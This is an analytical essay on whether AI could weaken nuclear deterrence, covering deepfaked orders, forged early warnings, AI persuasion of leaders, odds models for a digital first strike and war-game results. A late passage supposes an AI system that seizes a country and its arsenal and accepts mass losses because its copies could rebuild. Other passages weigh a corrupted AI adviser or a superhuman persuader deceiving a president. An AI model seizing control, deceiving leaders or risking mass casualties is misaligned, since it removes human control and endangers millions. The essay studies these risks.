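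The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system involved no AI. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, far too few for a real first strike. Dumbacher writes that if Petrov had believed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have had reason to launch.

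Petrov's decision to dismiss the warning is a good argument for keeping people in the warning process, but an attacker would want the duty officer to make the same decision during a real attack. An officer who has learned to doubt the system is less likely to start a war by mistake, but may also be easier to persuade that a true warning is false. Petrov's judgement depended partly on how he expected the United States to attack, and an officer with different expectations might have decided otherwise.

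Dumbacher argues that accuracy should come before speed, because the United States could still retaliate after an attack. She suggests, for example, giving intelligence staff a set period to validate the information behind a decision. This would also make deception less useful to an attacker, who would gain little by deceiving leaders for half an hour if they already planned to spend that long checking.

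Someone could also use a fake to try to stop people from fighting. A few weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but they kept fighting. Fakes have improved since then, so this one failure is only mildly reassuring. Ta Nea's *LOL στην κόλαση* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, says people in his laboratory's experiments can tell whether an image, recording or video is authentic only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

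However, crews check that a nuclear order is genuine without relying on the President's face or voice, so even a perfect imitation would not give an attacker the means to pass that check. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) argues more generally for institutional protections against deepfakes over digital ones. Crews' checks protect orders much better than they protect a leader's beliefs, because a President deceived by a deepfake may give a genuine order based on false information.

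### When nobody trusts the data

False information can do damage even if nobody believes it, because it may lead people to doubt true information as well. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that attacks on trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. As the algorithms that combine sensor data become more complex and operators understand them less, a small manipulation could make operators distrust everything the system shows them. Schneider thinks this could make accidental nuclear use far more likely, although there is little sign that past cyber operations made crises more violent.

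Distrust could make leaders hold back or launch, depending partly on what they already expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on a given day. Their system always detects a real attack and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If it reports an attack, the attack is about 99 percent likely to be real.

Now suppose the leaders learn that an intruder can forge warnings, and that this raises the daily chance of a false alarm to 1 in 100. The same report would be only about 9 percent likely to be true, and they would have good reason to wait. But in a severe crisis they might already think there is a 50 percent chance of an attack. A report from the same compromised system would then be about 99 percent likely to be true.

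Forged warnings would therefore help an attacker most if the target did not expect an attack. But an attacker would find it hard to make a state distrust its warnings without also making it suspicious, because a state that discovers forged warnings will probably start to expect an attack and may put its forces on alert.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. That could reduce the danger of false warnings, at least where leaders have time to be cautious. By contrast, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, amplifying people's blind spots and overwhelming decision-makers with information. If they are right, confusing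 people into a launch takes much less capable AI than reliably preventing one.

### Superhuman persuasion and AI advisers

People who expect superintelligence might object that we can learn little about it from experiments with today's models. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a generally superhuman AI would necessarily be superhuman at persuasion too. The author tentatively expects such an AI to be very effective at persuading an ordinary person who has no AI help, since algorithms that select what people see already shape their preferences without their noticing. But the author doesn't think it could manipulate at will a leader who has AI advisers, because the leader would trust the advisers more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

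The part about the unaided leader goes well beyond the data. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.6 points, even a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. Better training could add more, and a superintelligence might find methods of persuasion that can't be predicted from trends in current models. It would still have to reach the leader. Leaders have human advisers around them for most important decisions, but they also look at their phones without advisers present. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

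The truth may also be less of an advantage than the essay assumes. Participants in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both kinds about equally persuasive. A leader who can't check the claims might be swayed by whichever AI makes more of them. An adviser could do better by checking the other side's claims and showing the leader the evidence. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one AI tries to mislead a person while another advises them, so it is hard to say how much this would help.

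Trust in the adviser can be a weakness. Dumbacher cites research showing that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output, even on national security. One expert told Shaw and colleagues that a detailed, polished briefing written by AI could lead a President to assume that staff had already applied their own judgement to it. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) warns of a coming crisis of overconfidence as AI enters nuclear affairs. If an attacker corrupted the adviser, as RAND's experts feared, the leader's trust in it would help the attacker.

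Even an honest and very intelligent adviser would be better at judging arguments than data. It could spot a flaw in a stranger's argument that the President should wait. But if an intruder had altered the warning data to hide incoming missiles, the adviser would be working from the same false data as everyone else. In that case, a second sensor that the intruder hadn't reached would help the President more than a more intelligent adviser.

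## How certain an attacker would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would need to be almost 100 percent sure that a digital first strike would succeed. If they are right, AI could make such a strike much more likely to work without making anyone willing to try it. But some attackers might accept worse odds, and less capable AI could be enough for them.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

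Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could not test its malware on the victim's real command networks, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a virtual or physical model. The model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real networks, which states keep secret.

To be 95 percent confident that an attack works at least 99 percent of the time, an attacker would need about 300 successful trials and no failures. It would get no trials on the real networks, and trials on a replica would show only that the attack works on the replica. If the attacker is 90 percent sure that the replica matches the real networks in every way that matters, and a mismatch would make the attack fail, the overall chance of success can't be higher than 90 percent. More trials on the replica or more compute wouldn't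 raise that limit, but better intelligence about the networks would.

Operations sometimes work the first time on the real target. Stuxnet's builders practised on a copy and then succeeded in damaging the real centrifuges. But they could tolerate failure, and an attacker facing nuclear retaliation can't. The victim has never tested its retaliation under real conditions either, but this matters less because the victim only needs the attacker to think that retaliation might work.

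AGI might build a more accurate replica from the same intelligence, which would raise the true chance of success. The attacker's leaders would still have to decide whether to believe the AGI's estimate. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, warns that opaque AI advice can push officials towards acting because it comes with more confidence than the evidence justifies. In its example, a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct gives an official a 94 percent probability of an enemy launch. An official given a 99 percent chance that a first strike will succeed would have the same problem.

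### Two meanings of "95 percent effective"

The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the stakes unchanged, because the remaining 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. Against 600 warheads, roughly the number usually attributed to China, it would leave 30. (In the interview itself, Winter-Levy spoke of destroying 90 percent of the weapons and 10 percent getting through.)

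Winter-Levy also described an opposing view, damage limitation, which has long been US government policy but has less support among academics. Its supporters think losing two American cities is hugely different from losing twenty, so a strike that destroys most of an enemy's arsenal is very valuable. He said that how much damage a country would find unacceptable is a political question that is very hard to answer in advance. Rodriguez, the interviewer, found the argument that an attack with five weapons is extremely different from one with 300 compelling.

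The phrase "95 percent effective" could mean that a strike is certain to destroy 95 percent of the weapons, or that it has a 95 percent chance of stopping all of them. With 600 warheads, the first kind of strike guarantees retaliation with 30. The second carries a 1 in 20 chance of retaliation with all 600. The average is 30 warheads in both cases, but a government might feel very differently about the two strikes.

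A purely digital strike is more like the second gamble. It leaves the weapons intact, so if a launch order gets out by even one route, a large part of the force may receive it. Damage limitation is therefore a better argument for attacking the weapons than for attacking the network that controls them. It could support a digital attack that delays retaliation while missiles destroy most of the arsenal, but most of the reduction in damage would then come from the missiles.

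### Many paths and one shared flaw

An attacker's chance of stopping all retaliation depends on how many ways the victim can retaliate and whether those ways could fail together. Suppose the victim can retaliate by any of *n* independent paths, and the attacker blocks each one with probability *q*. The attacker then blocks all of them with probability *q*^*n*.

If *q* is 0.95, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of blocking all ten paths and about a 36 percent chance of blocking all twenty. To have a 99 percent chance of blocking all ten, it would need a *q* of about 0.999, or about one failure per thousand attempts on any given path.

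But the paths may not be independent. Different weapons might use the same satellite navigation system or the same kind of semiconductor, as Schneider points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the attacker has found a common-mode failure that disables every path at once. If it hasn't, it must block the paths one by one as before. Its overall chance of success is then

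*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

With *c* (the chance of a shared flaw) at 0.3, *q* at 0.95 and twenty paths, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.55. If a shared flaw were impossible, it would be roughly one in three.

This is a large improvement, but it still leaves a 45 percent chance of retaliation. To have a 99 percent chance of preventing retaliation with the same *q* and the same twenty paths, the attacker would need a *c* of about 0.98. It would have to be almost certain that it had found the flaw, that the flaw affected every path, and that the victim hadn't repaired it. Improving *q* instead is hardly easier. The attacker could fail on a given path only about once in 2,000 times without any shared flaw, or once in 1,400 times with *c* at 0.3.

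The assumptions in this calculation favour different camps:

| Assumption | Camp it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many paths that fail independently | Sceptics | Even a small chance of failure on each path adds up |
| One flaw shared by all the paths | Narrow tools | A single discovery could replace many separate attacks |
| Near-perfect success on paths with little in common | AGI or superintelligence | The attacker has to master each unfamiliar system |
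| At least one path that software cannot block | Sceptics | The chance of disarming the victim falls to zero |

Britain's sealed letters are a possible example of the last assumption. The shared flaw is probably the strongest case for the narrow-tools view, because current AI systems are best at searching for flaws. But finding a flaw in one component doesn't show that every other path depends on that component. To establish that, an attacker would have to understand the whole command system, including its backups.

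Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation being nearly certain, as Pimpale notes. In the example with the shared flaw, it is far from certain, so it would be fair to say that the AI had damaged deterrence. The sceptics could reply that a 45 percent chance of losing its major cities would still deter almost any government in peacetime. Both claims would be right, because retaliation that falls well short of "assured" can still be much too likely for an attacker to accept.

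### What players did with a cyber weapon

No government has faced this choice, so the best evidence about how people would make it comes from war games. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a series of games with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the games at American military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

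Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it had invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams chose their response from sixteen actions and explained their plan in writing.

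The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit, a way to attack the neighbour's nuclear command system. Another learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, a third was in both positions, and the fourth was in neither. The briefing said the exploit had a high probability of success and would cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time.

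| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Chose nuclear attack in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | 0 percent |
| Neither | 28 percent | 0 percent |

No team chose nuclear attack in the first scenario, and every team that chose it in the second had an exploit. The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 percent is only about six teams. Even so, this is some evidence that a cyber weapon against nuclear command could make its owner more willing to launch a nuclear attack.

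Most teams with an exploit still held back from nuclear attack. One player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of government for wanting to use the arsenal. This restraint gives some support to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because a high probability of cutting off retaliation was not enough for most of these players to attack.

They were much less cautious about using the exploit. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had a vulnerability. Many players considered it less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert. But one team gave its lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in response to a successful attack on its own command system. A team that used the exploit against such an opponent might have started a nuclear war with a step it considered fairly mild.

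The exploit also seems to have encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack alone, nineteen combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned other attacks without a cyberattack.

Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. The players had been told to expect a high probability of success, so their faith in the exploit had some basis. A better sign of overconfidence is that more than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, though nothing in their briefing suggested that they could use one.

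Teams in the games had no live opponent, and nobody risked losing a city. The researchers deliberately made the exploit a worst case, and they think such a weapon is unlikely unless the victim's command system is highly centralised and has very few backups. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often a real government would attack. But the comparison between teams is still useful because only their cyber capabilities and vulnerabilities differed.

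CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a different result. The Washington think tank ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who all had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Perhaps leaders respond more to a specific weapon they believe will work than to a general belief that one side has better AI.

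### Confidence in an attack that would fail

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a false belief can make it fail. Suppose a government thinks its digital first strike has a 99 percent chance of success when the true figure is 36 percent. It expects a 1 percent chance of retaliation but faces a 64 percent chance. It may not discover the mistake until its own missiles are in the air, and both countries could be destroyed even though the victim's retaliatory forces worked as intended.

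Such a mistake is harder to correct because no trial can settle a government's doubts or help an adviser prove an optimistic general wrong. In the war games, many players treated uncertainty about the exploit as a reason for confidence, whereas sceptics usually expect it to produce restraint. Similar uncertainty about their own vulnerabilities made players more cautious, even though the two briefings were worded almost identically.

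A government that is wrongly confident it has a secret way to stop retaliation might also refuse to compromise in a crisis, even if it never attacks, as in the cyber commitment problem that Lindsay describes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns more generally that new technologies may make decision-makers overconfident and more willing to take risks in a crisis.

The other side's fear adds to the danger. In the games, some teams that learned of a vulnerability responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automating retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani fear that responses like these could lead to unwanted launches.

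### How the standard changes with the attacker

The "almost 100 percent" standard makes sense for a government with a great deal to lose and no urgent reason to attack. To see how it might change, compare what an attacker would gain from success with what it would lose from failure, both measured against doing nothing. If it simply wants the best average outcome, it should attack when its chance of success is higher than

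loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The table applies this to four attackers, again with invented numbers. The gains and losses matter only relative to each other within a row.

| Attacker | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious state | 1 | 99 | 99 percent |
| State that sees a 50 percent chance of being attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 percent |
| AI system that can rebuild after heavy losses | 4 | 1 | 20 percent |
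| Group that wants only chaos | 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 percent |

This model is crude. It leaves out the moral cost of killing millions of people in a successful attack, and many leaders would refuse to gamble their country's existence at any odds. But the model shows that the certainty an attacker needs depends at least as much on its situation and values as on its technology.

A state that fears attack would accept a lower chance of success because it compares a strike with the risk of being attacked, rather than with peace. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will attack anyway, and that this would be as bad as retaliation, it expects to lose half of what it values even if it doesn't strike. In the earlier examples, it would then accept the 60 percent chance of success against ten paths and the 55 percent chance with a shared flaw, but not the 36 percent chance against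 twenty independent paths. Fear could therefore lead a state to accept tools it would otherwise reject as too unreliable.

The war games cast some doubt on this reasoning. In the second scenario, every team had good reason to fear a nuclear attack, yet no team with only a vulnerability chose to fire first. About half the players in those teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained, some because they doubted their own weapons would work. But teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability were very ready to use the exploit. One wrote that it had to assume its own command system was compromised, so it would attack the neighbour's to "buy time". Fear may therefore reduce how certain an attacker needs to be before a digital attack more than before a nuclear one.

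Fear of losing an AI race is probably a weaker motive than fear of an incoming attack. Winter-Levy pointed out that states know what nuclear war looks like, but it is very unclear what life would be like after a rival won the race to AGI, or whether it would be so bad. A government that shared this view would hesitate to risk nuclear war to stop a rival from reaching AGI first.

A group that wants only chaos can tolerate almost any rate of failure. If it makes twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of disrupting something important, it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A state trying to block twenty paths, with a 5 percent chance of failing on each, has the same 64 percent chance of failing overall, because it needs every attempt to work. Narrow tools could well be good enough for the group if its targets didn't notice the early failures. But it would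 have no missiles to exploit a delay, so it couldn't carry out a disarming strike. The danger is that it might provoke a country that does have missiles.

An AI system that controlled a country might accept losses that no human government would, because its surviving copies could rebuild. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) observe in *Out of the Loop* that computers don't care about the consequences of using nuclear weapons unless someone programs them to. An AI system that did value human lives could be as cautious as any government, so its tolerance for losses would depend on its goals and not just its intelligence. A human leader who felt safe in a bunker and cared little about civilians might also accept a high risk.

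There is little evidence about how AI systems would choose. The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had AI models play through simulated nuclear crises and called the results "sobering", but according to War on the Rocks, commentators have drawn sweeping and opposite conclusions from them. A system that could take over a country and its nuclear arsenal would probably be far more capable than a hacking tool. The attacker that would need the least certainty before starting a nuclear war might therefore be possible only with AGI or superintelligence, which gives some unexpected support to people who worry mainly about those systems.

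At the other extreme, a cautious state might not attack even if it were certain of avoiding nuclear retaliation. The United States held back throughout its nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and thought the public wouldn't tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

This example covers only one country in unusual circumstances. The American arsenal was small for most of that period, and the Soviet army could have responded in Europe, so doubts about whether an attack would work may explain some of the restraint. The United States also had less reason to fear its rival than it would have in a fast AI race, where another country might soon gain the same advantage. But American leaders knew by 1949 that their monopoly had ended, and they still didn't attack during the following years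 of nuclear primacy.
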